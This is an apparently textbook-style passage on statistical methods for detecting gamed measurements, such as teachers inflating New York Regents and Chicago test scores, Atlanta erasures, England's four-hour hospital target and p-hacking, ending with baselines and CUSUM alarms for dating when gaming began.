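He tried the test on two kinds of vote. In contested elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, the distribution of the Democratic candidate's margin showed no jump at zero, as one would hope of a secret ballot with many voters. In roll-call votes inside the House from 1857 to 2004, the test gave strong evidence of manipulation. This can happen even when votes are counted correctly, because members vote publicly and can trade support across bills, and because the bills most likely to reach the floor are those that somebody expects to pass narrowly.

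The test can miss manipulation that moves scores across the threshold in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers marking a test that decides which pupils must attend summer school. They fail some pupils who had barely passed, because summer school would help them, and pass equally many who had barely failed, because it would harm them. Many scores are false, but the density is still smooth. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, set out the extra assumption under which the test may detect the kinds of manipulation that matter for the design.

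### New York's Regents examinations

High-school pupils in New York must pass Regents examinations in five core subjects to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and in the 2000s the cut-offs that mattered most were 55 for the lowest diploma and 65 for the standard one. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions. State rules required schools to re-mark mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64.

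Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City pupils took between the 2003–04 and 2009–10 school years. They used only each pupil's first attempt at a subject, because pupils who fail try again and stop once they pass, which could by itself produce an excess of scores just above the cut-off. They fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the scores outside windows around the cut-offs. The marking rules let them set these windows in advance, which analysts of tax data usually can't do. The windows started at 50 and 60. They usually ended at the cut-off itself in mathematics and science, but a few points higher in English, where one extra essay mark typically added four points to the final score and could turn a 63 into a 67.

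Teachers had pushed an estimated 5.7% of all core exams over a cut-off. Within the windows, the estimated share was 43.9%. The denominator for this second figure also includes the predicted results at the cut-off, so the same formula would give 30% rather than 37% for the invented table. Across schools, the share within the windows ranged from 24% at the 10th percentile to 56% at the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a share near zero.

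Pupils could not have produced this pattern, because only the markers had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores. Nor does the correction of genuine errors in the second marking explain it, since honest correction would have lowered some scores and carried others well past the cut-off. In mathematics and science, almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65, while the missing scores were spread over the five points below. City pupils in grades three to eight also took tests with important cut-offs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and the scores showed no jump.

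The best evidence came from what happened when the marking rules changed. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the pattern in February 2011, and in May the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers that fell just short. In 2012 about half of the city's high schools sent their June papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. By June 2013 every school did so. Dee and colleagues estimated the manipulated share of scores around the 65 cut-off in each year:

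| June exams | Schools that joined central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-scoring banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, first group marked centrally | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, all marked centrally | none detectable | none detectable |

The drop in 2011 followed both the ban and the newspaper story, so fear of exposure may account for some of it. The 2012 comparison is cleaner, since staff in both groups of schools had seen the same news coverage and worked under the same ban, and there was no sign that officials had picked the first group for its marking habits. The comparison still does not show what central marking would have done without the ban, because no school tried central marking alone.

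Central marking served as an audit, because outsiders with no interest in the result applied the same marking scheme to the same kind of paper. The excess disappeared, so the cluster of Regents scores just above the cut-off was gaming, and mostly falsification, even if the teachers meant well. Pupils near the cut-off had also missed out on learning. After the reforms, more of them failed at first and retook the exam, and the share who scored at least 70 within two years rose by 9.6 percentage points. Pupils whose scores teachers had inflated were an estimated 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma.

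The motive, which matters for predicting when gaming will begin, is harder to establish. Pressure on schools seems to explain little of the manipulation. The manipulated share of scores within the windows was 60% in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city accountability systems arrived, and 42% afterwards. Schools that had missed their federal targets manipulated 44.1% of scores in the windows, against 43.8% for schools that had met them. In a randomised trial that paid staff partly for Regents results, the schools with bonuses manipulated slightly less than the others. Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of barely failing, and that habits passed among groups of colleagues. A school's earlier rate of manipulation predicted most of its later rate where all the teachers in a subject had stayed, but almost none of it where they had all left.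 An analyst who took the start of school accountability as the onset of gaming would have dated it at least a year or two late, and possibly decades late.

### England's four-hour target

English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival (98% until late 2010). In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the $140 it earned from an average patient. Managers whose hospitals repeatedly missed the target could lose their jobs.

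Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The distribution of waits had a huge spike just before the four-hour target. They counted visits in ten-minute bins and fitted a tenth-degree polynomial to the counts outside a window from 180 to 400 minutes. They chose the lower limit by eye, then adjusted the upper limit until the excess visits before four hours equalled the missing visits after. They estimated that the target cut the average wait by 21 minutes for patients inside the window, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after the deadline to before it.

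The spike looks much like the one in New York. Staff could have produced the same spike by recording false departure times, in which case the 21 minutes would be fictitious. To test for this, Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the recorded waits, much as researchers did in New Zealand, and estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. But this check would miss false times that a nurse had deliberately made irregular, so it needed support from data that staff could not falsify.

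That further indicator was mortality, taken from official death records. Using it was not straightforward, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving some of them to before the deadline would raise the death rate recorded there, even if the target had no effect on anybody's health. To remove this effect, the researchers worked out what the death rate would be if only the mix of patients had changed:

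expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left before the deadline anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients who would have left after it)

Here ρ is the first group's share of patients recorded in the hour before the deadline, and the two rates come from smooth curves fitted as before. Suppose the rates are 2% and 4%, and a quarter of the patients in that hour have moved there from later. The expected rate is then 2.5%. If the observed rate is 2.1%, the target has reduced mortality by 0.4 percentage points.

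The real estimate was also about 0.4 points, a 14% fall in deaths within 30 days. After a year the reduction was about 3%. False times would have moved patients between parts of the records without changing who died, and the adjustment for patient mix allows for such moves. So the fall in mortality is evidence that care really changed.

This argument depends on staff not having favoured healthier patients when deciding whom to hurry (or whose times to alter). The researchers tested this with characteristics that emergency care cannot change. After the same adjustment, there was no unexplained difference in age, arrival by ambulance or the risk of death predicted from patients' backgrounds. The patients moved forward had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated fall in mortality too small.

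The target also raised the probability of admission to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. An admission stops the clock, but the researchers found no significant increase in inpatient procedures or length of stay, and described the extra admissions as largely placeholders. These admissions still cost the government money, and total payments for treatment over 30 days rose by about 5%. On the definition used here, an admission that serves only to stop the clock is gaming. The spike therefore included both faster care, which was the target's purpose, and admissions that did patients little apparent good, and the two could not be told apart from its shape alone.

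Two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, reduced mortality. Among patients with more severe diagnoses, the target shortened waits more but did not increase admissions more, and mortality fell more. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but had a similar effect on waits, and mortality fell by about the same amount. According to a summary on VoxEU, this part of the evidence is not causal. Black (2022) provides some separate support in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, opposing plans to abolish the target and citing a study of two years of complete English records.

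### Piles without gaming and gaming without piles

The smooth curve is an assumption about results that nobody observed. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, which addresses the use of bunching to estimate how strongly taxpayers respond to tax rates. If many incomes cluster where a higher rate begins, taxpayers may be responding strongly, or many of them may have wanted incomes near that level anyway. The size of the cluster cannot determine both the strength of the response and the distribution of preferred incomes. Fitting a polynomial to the data outside the window does not solve this problem, because those data contain no information about preferences inside it.

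Their reanalysis of American tax returns from the 1960s shows how much the result can depend on the assumed curve. They estimated an elasticity, the percentage rise in reported income when taxpayers keep 1% more of each extra dollar. In place of the assumed curve, they required only that the density of preferences inside the window stay between its values at the two edges. The elasticity could then be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.14 with a window of $1,000 either side of the threshold, and anywhere from 0 to 1.5 with $4,000 either side, which covers almost every view in the debate.

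A count of moved results depends less on assumptions than an elasticity does, because it doesn't have to be converted into a strength of preference. In the invented table, if the true count at 65 without gaming were 400 instead of 300, the excess would still be 390 rather than 490. There would be no excess only if 790 pupils naturally scored 65 while just 150 scored 64, which is implausible. Blomquist and colleagues accept that bunching shows that taxpayers respond, provided that preferences vary smoothly, and object only to estimates of how much they respond.

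When New York eventually moved to central marking, the distribution without manipulation turned out to be smooth at the cut-off. Most places lack such a check. England, for example, has no systematic data on waits from before the target. Gruber and colleagues could only show that waits at a large American hospital had no spike at four hours, and that their results changed little when the window started anywhere from 160 to 200 minutes. Their curve has to span a gap of more than three and a half hours, so the exact size of the effect in England is less certain than its existence.

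A scoring scale can produce an excess at one score without any gaming. On the June 2004 Regents biology exam, two different raw marks converted to a final score of 77, while only one converted to 76 and one to 78. As a result, 1,820 students scored 77, compared with 915 at 76 and 917 at 78. If 77 had been the pass mark, an analyst could have mistaken the roughly 900 extra scores for inflation by teachers. Dee and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each count by the number of raw marks that convert to that score. Rounding can also produce an excess in recorded times. If a nurse rounds times to the nearest ten minutes, they will cluster at 230, 240 and 250 minutes, so an analyst should compare the excess at a 240-minute deadline with those at other round numbers.

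A break can also appear because results on the wrong side of the threshold are missing from the data, which complicates the study of published p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If journals reject insignificant results, published p-values above 0.05 become scarce even when every researcher is honest. Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016), in *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back*, collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and tried to allow for this. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. Results displaced from the higher range made up 10% to 20% of the narrowly significant ones. They concluded that journals' preferences alone could not explain the pattern, and that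 researchers had been choosing analyses that gave significant results.

Gaming that does not aim at the threshold leaves no excess of results just past it. Dee and colleagues note that their method captures only the extra manipulation around a cut-off, and cannot separate generous marking that varies smoothly across all scores from real differences in knowledge. Coaching for familiar questions is usually just as diffuse, because it helps pupils throughout the range. If New York's teachers had added three points to every paper, the distribution would have shifted upward and stayed smooth, and detecting the change would have required outside markers or a second test.

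## Improbable answer patterns and the Chicago teacher-cheating study

A teacher who corrects pupils' wrong answers after a test may leave the distribution of scores smooth, but the pattern of answers can still look improbable.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for improbable answer patterns in Chicago's public schools. Every May, pupils there took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which had one reading and three mathematics sections, each with 30 to 60 multiple-choice questions. The test papers usually reached schools a week or two early. After the test, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by removing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave staff both time and an excuse to handle the sheets. The economists analysed answers from grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years. They did not have the answer sheets themselves, so they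 could not look for erasures. They also could not tell whether a teacher had altered the sheets, given pupils answers during the test or taught them a stolen question beforehand. They called all of these teacher cheating, even when an administrator was responsible.

### Gains that disappear

Good teachers and dishonest ones can both produce a large gain in a year. The difference should appear a year later, because pupils keep some of what they learned but get no lasting benefit from answers that somebody else filled in. Jacob and Levitt's first indicator combines the two years:

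SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

The ranks run from 0 to 1 and compare a class with all others in the same subject, grade and year. The next year's gain follows the same pupils, who are usually spread across several classes by then.

Suppose two classes both rank 0.95 this year. If the first class's pupils rank 0.50 next year, its SCORE is 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15. If the second class's pupils rank 0.10, its SCORE is 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. Squaring gives extra weight to extreme results. A class with ranks of 0.75 and 0.25 gets 1.13, while one with ranks of 1.00 and 0.50 gets 1.25, although both ranks fall by 0.50.

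SCORE will miss a dishonest teacher whose pupils move on to another dishonest teacher, because the pupils' gains then seem to last. It also requires three consecutive years of results for each pupil, which excludes eighth-graders because Chicago did not give the test in ninth grade.

### Four measures of suspicious answers

The other indicator comes from the pupils' answers. For every question, Jacob and Levitt estimated the probability that a pupil would choose A, B, C or D, using a multinomial logit, a standard statistical model of choices among several options. They based the estimates on the choices of pupils in the same grade and year with similar backgrounds and past and future scores. Including future scores protects good teachers, because pupils who really learned a lot this year should also do well next year, so the model gives them a higher probability of answering correctly.

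The first of the four measures is based on the least likely block of identical answers in the class. For every possible run of three to seven consecutive questions, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the answers each pupil gave, then multiplies these products across all the pupils who gave the same answers. The measure is the smallest result.

A block of identical correct answers is much less likely on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose ten pupils in a class of 30 all answer the same five consecutive questions correctly on a 40-question test. If these are the first five questions, which are usually easy, each pupil might have a 90% chance of getting each one right, and the probability of the whole block is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If they are the last five, which are usually hard, the chance might be 30% per question, and the probability of the block is 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁷.

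These probabilities need a correction, because anyone who searches through enough blocks will find an unlikely one. A class of 30 contains about a billion possible groups of pupils, and a 40-question test has about 750,000 combinations of a starting question, a length from three to seven and a sequence of answers. That makes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ possible blocks. Multiplying a block's probability by this number gives an upper limit on the chance of finding any block that is at least as unlikely. The limit is about six in a trillion for the hard questions, so luck is still a very implausible explanation, but it is far above 1 for the easy questions, so that block is not evidence of cheating.

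This simplified version of the correction assumes that pupils answer independently, which pupils who share lessons do not. Jacob and Levitt also assumed independence in their calculations, so they did not treat the resulting probabilities as literal odds. They adjusted for class size and test length, then ranked each class against the others. Shared lessons distort this ranking only if they make answers more alike in some classes than in others, for example because one teacher drilled a topic that the rest skipped.

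The answers in the block don't have to be correct. In many classes the most unusual block included some wrong answers, which could happen if a teacher filled in the sheets from memory and made mistakes.

A more careful cheat might avoid changing answers to consecutive questions, so the second measure captures how similar pupils' answers are across the whole test. If a model gives each pupil in a class of 20 a 40% chance of choosing A on one question, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, the expected counts are eight, six, four and two. The analyst subtracts these from the actual counts, squares the differences, adds them up and divides by the class size. The result is 10 if everybody chooses A, but 22 if everybody chooses D, because unanimity on an unpopular answer is more surprising. Pupils who answered independently would produce about 0.7 on average. The measure is the average of these results over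 all the questions.

The third measure is the variance of the same results across questions. A teacher who changes only four answers on a 40-question test, but changes them for every student, might produce a result of 10 on those four questions and 0.7 on the others. The average would be about 1.6 and the variance nearly 8. A class whose answers are slightly too alike on every question could have the same average, but its variance would be close to zero.

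The fourth measure identifies pupils who miss easy questions and get hard ones right. It compares each pupil with all the others in the city who had the same total score. Suppose 90% of them answered question 1 correctly and 10% answered question 40 correctly. A pupil who got question 1 right and question 40 wrong differs from these averages by 0.1 on each question, and the squared differences add up to 0.02. A pupil who did the reverse differs by 0.9 on each, and the squares add up to 1.62. The analyst adds the squares over all the questions, subtracts the average sum for pupils with that total score, and adds up the results for the class.

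The four measures have different units, so Jacob and Levitt again used ranks within each subject, grade and year:

ANSWERS = (rank 1)² + (rank 2)² + (rank 3)² + (rank 4)²

### Estimating prevalence without a cut-off

An honest class can have a high SCORE or a high ANSWERS value by chance, and any line between normal and suspicious values is arbitrary. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many more classes were extreme on both indicators than honest classes alone would produce, so they did not have to decide which classes had cheated.

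The economists sorted the classes by ANSWERS and calculated the share at each level that was in the top 5% on SCORE. The share barely rose up to about the 75th percentile of ANSWERS, but rose sharply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. The economists extended the nearly flat line from the 50th–75th percentiles out to the 99th, and attributed the excess above it to cheating.

Suppose there are 10,000 classes. If all were honest and the two indicators were unrelated, the top 5% on each would contain 500 classes, and about 25 would be in both groups by chance. If 135 are actually in both, the excess is 110, or 1.1% of all classes. This excess is an estimate of how many classes cheated, but it can't be used to tell which of the 135 did.

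The method assumes that cheating classes would have looked like the others if nobody had cheated, and that the weak relation between the indicators in honest classes stays the same into the tail. The second assumption is harder to defend because nobody can observe honest classes separately in the tail. If it is badly wrong, less extreme cut-offs should give a very different result, so Jacob and Levitt tried nine combinations, from the 80th to the 95th percentile on each indicator. The estimated share of classes that cheated stayed between 1.1% and 2.1% for a given section of the test, and between 3.4% and 5.6% for at least one of the four sections. They summarised the latter range as a minimum of 4% to 5% of classes a year.

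The economists also shuffled pupils into imaginary classes and applied the same method. They found no cheating, so the formulas do not create the excess by themselves. But this test does little to rule out shared teaching as the cause, since pupils in the imaginary classes had no teacher in common. The economists therefore checked which questions had the most similar answers in suspected classes. If a teacher had spent months on fractions, for example, these questions should often have tested the same skill, but they did so no more often than in other classes.

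Suspicious results also clustered in ways that chance would not explain. A class that appeared to have cheated on one other section was about ten times as likely to have suspicious results on a given section as a class with no other suspicious results. A class that appeared to have cheated on all three other sections was more than 50 times as likely. Suspicious results were less common in classes that combined two grades, where a cheating teacher would have needed two sets of answers, and more common where third-grade teachers gave the test to their own pupils.

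### Simulated cheats and good teachers

Jacob and Levitt altered real answers to see how much cheating their method would catch. They simulated crude cheating, in which a teacher corrects the same consecutive questions for several pupils, and careful cheating, in which the corrections are scattered at random.

| Simulated cheating | Crude version caught | Careful version caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers, a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
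| Six answers, half the class | Under 60% | 34% |
| Six answers, the whole class | Very likely | Almost always |

The poor results for moderate cheating come mainly from SCORE. Class averages vary so much from year to year that a few extra marks will not make a weak class's gain look unusual. The simulation also included an honest teacher who raised the scores of half the class by six questions each. Those pupils improved most on the easiest questions they had been getting wrong, and kept some of the gain the following year. The method wrongly labelled such a teacher a cheat only 2% of the time.

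So the estimate of 4% to 5% probably leaves out many cases of moderate cheating. It also entirely omits practices such as giving extra time, which helps pupils without making their answers look strange. In many classes, almost every pupil ended the test with the same letter repeated several times, apparently because teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so. The test had no penalty for guessing, so this could only raise scores. Jacob and Levitt excluded this practice because a teacher could defend it as legitimate advice, but it is still gaming under the definition used here.

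### Higher stakes in 1996

Until 1996, Chicago used the Iowa tests mainly to tell parents and teachers how children were doing. That year the district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school failed to improve, the district could close it and remove all its staff. From 1997, pupils in certain grades also had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up to the next grade.

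Across all classes, suspected cheating rose slightly after these changes, but the increase could have been due to chance. In classes one standard deviation below average, the estimated rate of cheating on a given section rose by 0.43 percentage points in response to one policy and 0.65 in response to the other, both large increases compared with the overall rate of 1.1%. Above-average classes, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

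A flaw in the indicators would not easily explain this pattern, because it would have had to appear in weak classes just as the rules changed. But the small average increase suggests that much of the suspected cheating, like the manipulation in New York, had begun before the stakes rose.

The result also leaves the teachers' motive unclear. Probation put jobs at risk, but the promotion rule had no direct effect on teachers' pay. Some teachers may have cheated to keep pupils from repeating a grade.

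### The 2002 retest

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a retest. The district already retested about 100 classes a year, but it had seldom punished anyone. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results. Specially trained staff gave pupils another version of the test three to four weeks after the official one and closely guarded the answer sheets.

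The original method could not identify a cheating class until its pupils had taken the following year's test. In 2002 those scores did not exist, so the economists could use only the score gains and answers from that year. The retest was therefore a trial of early detection, with a delay of weeks instead of a year.

The budget allowed no more than 120 retests, and the district carried out 117. The classes fell into five groups. Some had both large gains and suspicious answers. Others had suspicious answers but ordinary gains, perhaps because a poor teacher had cheated to hide how little pupils had learned. Four were the subject of anonymous complaints. For comparison, the district also retested classes with large gains and normal answers, and classes chosen at random. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale in this table:

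| Group | Classes | Reading gain, 2001–02 | Reading change on retest | Mathematics gain, 2001–02 | Mathematics change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous complaints | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – | – |
| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
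| Random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Not every class took both retests. In reading, the main group of suspect classes lost more than a year's progress in a few weeks. Staff had told pupils that the retest would not affect them, so some of the fall could have come from lower effort, but the randomly chosen classes were told the same and lost only 2.3 points. Some of the fall could also have occurred because exceptional results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. However, the classes with large gains and normal answer patterns, which served as a check on this, kept nearly all of their gains. None of them lost more than 7 points in reading, while over 80% of the main suspect classes did.

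The mathematics results were less clear, partly because the district retested a suspected class on all three sections even if only one had looked suspicious. After the retest, the main suspects' gain was still 19.3 points, above the city average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt attribute this to the lack of scores from the following year. Without those scores, the method is more likely to flag classes with large gains, including real ones. Early detection therefore meant suspecting some successful honest teachers, whom SCORE was supposed to protect.

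The district investigated the 29 classes whose scores fell the most, by an average of more than a full school year. It inspected erasures and visited the schools. At least two schools showed signs of organised cheating by administrators, though most cases looked like the work of individual teachers. By the time *Rotten Apples* came out, the district had begun disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff.

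The retest also showed which measures were most useful. Being in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a fall of about 10 points, with the other measures held constant. Being in the top 1% for overall similarity predicted a fall of 5 points, and for identical blocks, 3 points. The variance measure predicted almost nothing. Identical blocks are the most striking sign, but a teacher can easily avoid creating them. Avoiding the hard-and-easy pattern is more difficult because the teacher would need to know which questions each pupil was likely to miss.

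The original formula weighted all four measures equally, which now looked like a mistake. The number of measures on which a class ranked in the top 1% predicted score drops better than the combined ranking did, and classes in the top 1% on all four lost about 21 points. However, the idea of reweighting and the new weights both came from the same unusual sample, in which most classes were already under suspicion, so the weights might work less well across a whole district.

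### Erasures in Atlanta

An analyst who has the answer sheets can count how often somebody erased a wrong answer and marked the right one. If a question has a dark mark and a much fainter one, a scanner records the dark mark as the answer and the faint one as an erasure.

Georgia used the method on a small scale after the summer of 2008, when fifth-graders who had failed the state mathematics test sat it again. The average school's pupils gained 16.4 points, but six schools' pupils gained more than 40. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009) gives their erasures, along with those of a comparison sample of nearly 2,000 pupils:

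| School | Gain in points | Erasures per pupil | Wrong-to-right erasures per pupil | Auditors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atherton | 75.7 | 21.7 | 15.2 | Somebody changed answers |
| Burroughs-Molette | 57.2 | 11.0 | 7.0 | Somebody changed answers |
| Fair Street | 53.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | No sign of changed answers |
| Adamsville | 48.4 | 4.3 | 1.8 | Too little evidence to pursue |
| Parklane | 44.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 | Somebody changed answers |
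| Deerwood | 41.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 | Somebody changed answers |
| Comparison sample | – | 2.1 | 0.8 | – |

Fair Street shows why a large gain isn't enough to accuse a school of cheating. Its gain was the third largest, but its pupils erased less than those in the comparison sample. It was also the only one of the six schools that had already met its federal target in the spring, so it had less reason to cheat. Still, a low erasure count rules out only changes made after the test, since a teacher who gave pupils the answers beforehand would leave few erasures.

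The state then ordered an analysis of the spring 2009 tests in every elementary and middle school. The Georgia Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011) describes how the testing company compared each class's wrong-to-right erasures with the state average for the same grade and subject, and flagged classes more than three standard deviations above it. More than a fifth of classes were flagged in 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools outside Atlanta.

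The investigators put the chance of a result more than three standard deviations from the average at one in 370. This figure assumes a normal curve and includes unusually low results as well as high ones. Honest classes may exceed the threshold more often than the curve predicts, because some teachers tell everyone to check their work. But some Atlanta classes were 20 to 50 standard deviations above the average, and no plausible correction would make those results ordinary.

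The investigators used the erasures to decide where to look and whom to question. They had some sheets scanned again, counted thousands by hand and conducted more than 2,100 interviews. They concluded that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed. Some had corrected sheets at weekend gatherings, using answer keys printed on transparent plastic. According to Education Week (2011), the district later planned to investigate any school whose scores rose more than expected. The same statewide analysis prompted an inquiry in Dougherty County, where Education Week (2012) reports evidence of cheating in at least 11 of 26 schools.

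Parks Middle School had the highest share of flagged classes in Georgia, at 89.5%. In 2010, after press coverage and with state monitors in some of the district's schools, its share fell to 4%. Pupils' habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the drop supports the conclusion that adults had made most of the earlier answer changes.

The delay in detecting cheating at Parks had little to do with the statistics. The Special Investigators found that cheating there began in 2006, when the share of eighth-graders who met the mathematics standard jumped from 24% to 86%. The erasure analysis came four years later. Across the district, cheating went back at least to 2001. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) dates clear warnings, which the district ignored, to the winter of 2005–06.

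Erasure counts can also help separate different kinds of cheating. Apperson, Bueno and Sass (2016), in *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, studied an unnamed urban district where teachers had cheated on a large scale until state monitors arrived in 2010. They subtracted each pupil's wrong-to-right erasures from the number of correct answers to estimate how many the pupil had got right at first. Between 2009 and 2010 this estimate fell sharply in grades one and two but changed little in grades three to five. In grades one and two, teachers read the questions aloud and could hint at the answer through their tone of voice. The fall suggests that teachers in those grades had been helping pupils during the test, which erasures alone would not have revealed.

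### Innocent patterns and what a retest can settle

Pupils sometimes mark a series of answers in the wrong column, then notice and correct them all. Apperson and colleagues mention this as an honest source of many wrong-to-right erasures. It can explain one pupil's strange answer sheet, but it would rarely happen to most of a class.

Shared teaching better explains unusual answers across a whole class. If a teacher has spent weeks on the Underground Railroad and the reading test includes a passage about it, the pupils will do unusually well on the same few questions. They may also share a mistake. Jacob and Levitt's model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer that is popular throughout the city, so a class that chooses it will not look very suspicious. But the model cannot account for a mistake that only one teacher has taught.

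Seating also matters, because pupils can copy from each other without the teacher's help. According to an abstract by Levitt and Ming-Jen Lin, quoted on Blattman's blog, matching wrong answers are stronger evidence of student cheating than matching correct ones. Such cheating almost disappeared under random seating and closer monitoring. In Chicago, the economists checked whether pupils with suspicious answers in one year tended to have them in other years, as habitual copiers would. These pupils did not, which suggests that the teacher or the school was responsible.

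A supervised retest can settle some of these questions. Pupils who learned a topic well will still know it a few weeks later, and pupils with a shared misconception will probably repeat it, so neither group's score should fall much. A gain that came from altered answer sheets will vanish. Chicago had done this earlier, in the mid-1980s, when the district retested 23 suspect schools and 17 others. Jacob and Levitt report that the suspect schools did much worse. At Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, 89% of the erasures on one test had changed a wrong answer to a right one, and scores fell significantly when pupils took another test.

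But a large fall in scores does not show who cheated, because gains from copying a neighbour or seeing the questions in advance would also disappear on a different, carefully supervised version of the test. Investigators need erasures, seating plans or interviews to distinguish these kinds of cheating from altered answer sheets.

A stable score does not rule out coaching, because the retest used the same kind of questions as the official test. Some of the Chicago teachers whose classes kept their gains may have been better at preparing pupils for the Iowa test than at teaching them mathematics.

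## Dating the onset and limiting false alarms

A retest can show that a gain was false, but not when the false gains began. Atlanta's erasure counts exposed cheating in one spring, but tracing it back to earlier years took a long investigation. Dating the onset from the measures alone requires a series of comparisons that starts before the gaming does.

### A baseline and a known date

The readings from before the onset form the baseline. The analyst calculates their average and standard deviation, then puts each later reading on a standard scale:

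z = (gap − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

A z of 2 means the gap is two standard deviations wider than usual. Subtracting the average removes any constant, harmless gap, such as the one that steady improvement produces when the carry-over rate is below 1. The subtraction doesn't help if gaming had already begun, because the baseline then includes it. An analyst who used New York's exam results from 2003 as a baseline would have treated widespread manipulation as normal.

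When stakes changed on a known date, the simplest estimate of their effect is the average gap afterwards minus the average gap before. A comparison group that faced no new stakes shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. Suppose the gap rises from 2 points to 7 in schools with new stakes, and from 2 to 4 in schools without them, because the whole state adopted a new curriculum. The stakes then account for 3 of the 5 points. With four readings before and four after in each group, and a standard deviation of 1.5 points per reading, the 95% margin on that estimate is about 3 points, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

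The date the stakes changed is only a guess at when gaming began. In New Zealand's hospitals, gaming grew only after the target was introduced, while much of the cheating in Chicago probably predated the new rules. Companies may react as soon as a government announces a rule, years before it takes effect. An analyst should therefore plot the gap year by year as well as compare averages.

### When nobody knows the date

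An analyst with a complete series can split it at every possible date and pick the split with the largest difference between the two sides. That difference will often look significant even in pure noise, because it is the largest of many. The cut-off therefore has to be about 3 standard errors, instead of the usual 2 or so for a single date chosen in advance.

Someone who wants an alarm while the gaming is still going on needs a rule that works reading by reading. Waiting for one very large reading is slow. If the alarm goes off only when z exceeds 3, false alarms come about once in 740 readings, but a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes 44 readings to detect on average. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule, which comes from industrial quality control, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

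S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

S starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds h. Subtracting k from each reading pulls S back towards zero when nothing has changed. S never falls below zero, so a run of narrow gaps can't hide a later widening. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift the analyst wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

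In this invented series, k is 0.5, h is 5, and gaming begins between readings 5 and 6:

| Reading | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 13 | 1.7 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the eighth reading after the onset, although no single z was above 2.1. The last time S was at zero estimates the onset, and here that estimate is exactly right. The average z since then, about 1.2, estimates the size of the shift. Estimates from real data are rougher, because S may already be above zero by chance when gaming starts, which makes the estimated date too early, or it may drop back to zero soon afterwards, which makes it too late. If gaming grows gradually, the alarm takes longer and the estimated onset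 is usually late.

The choice of h is a compromise between false alarms and detection delay. These average figures for k = 0.5 come from the tables of SAS, a statistical software company:

| h | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a 0.5 SD shift | 1 SD shift | 2 SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
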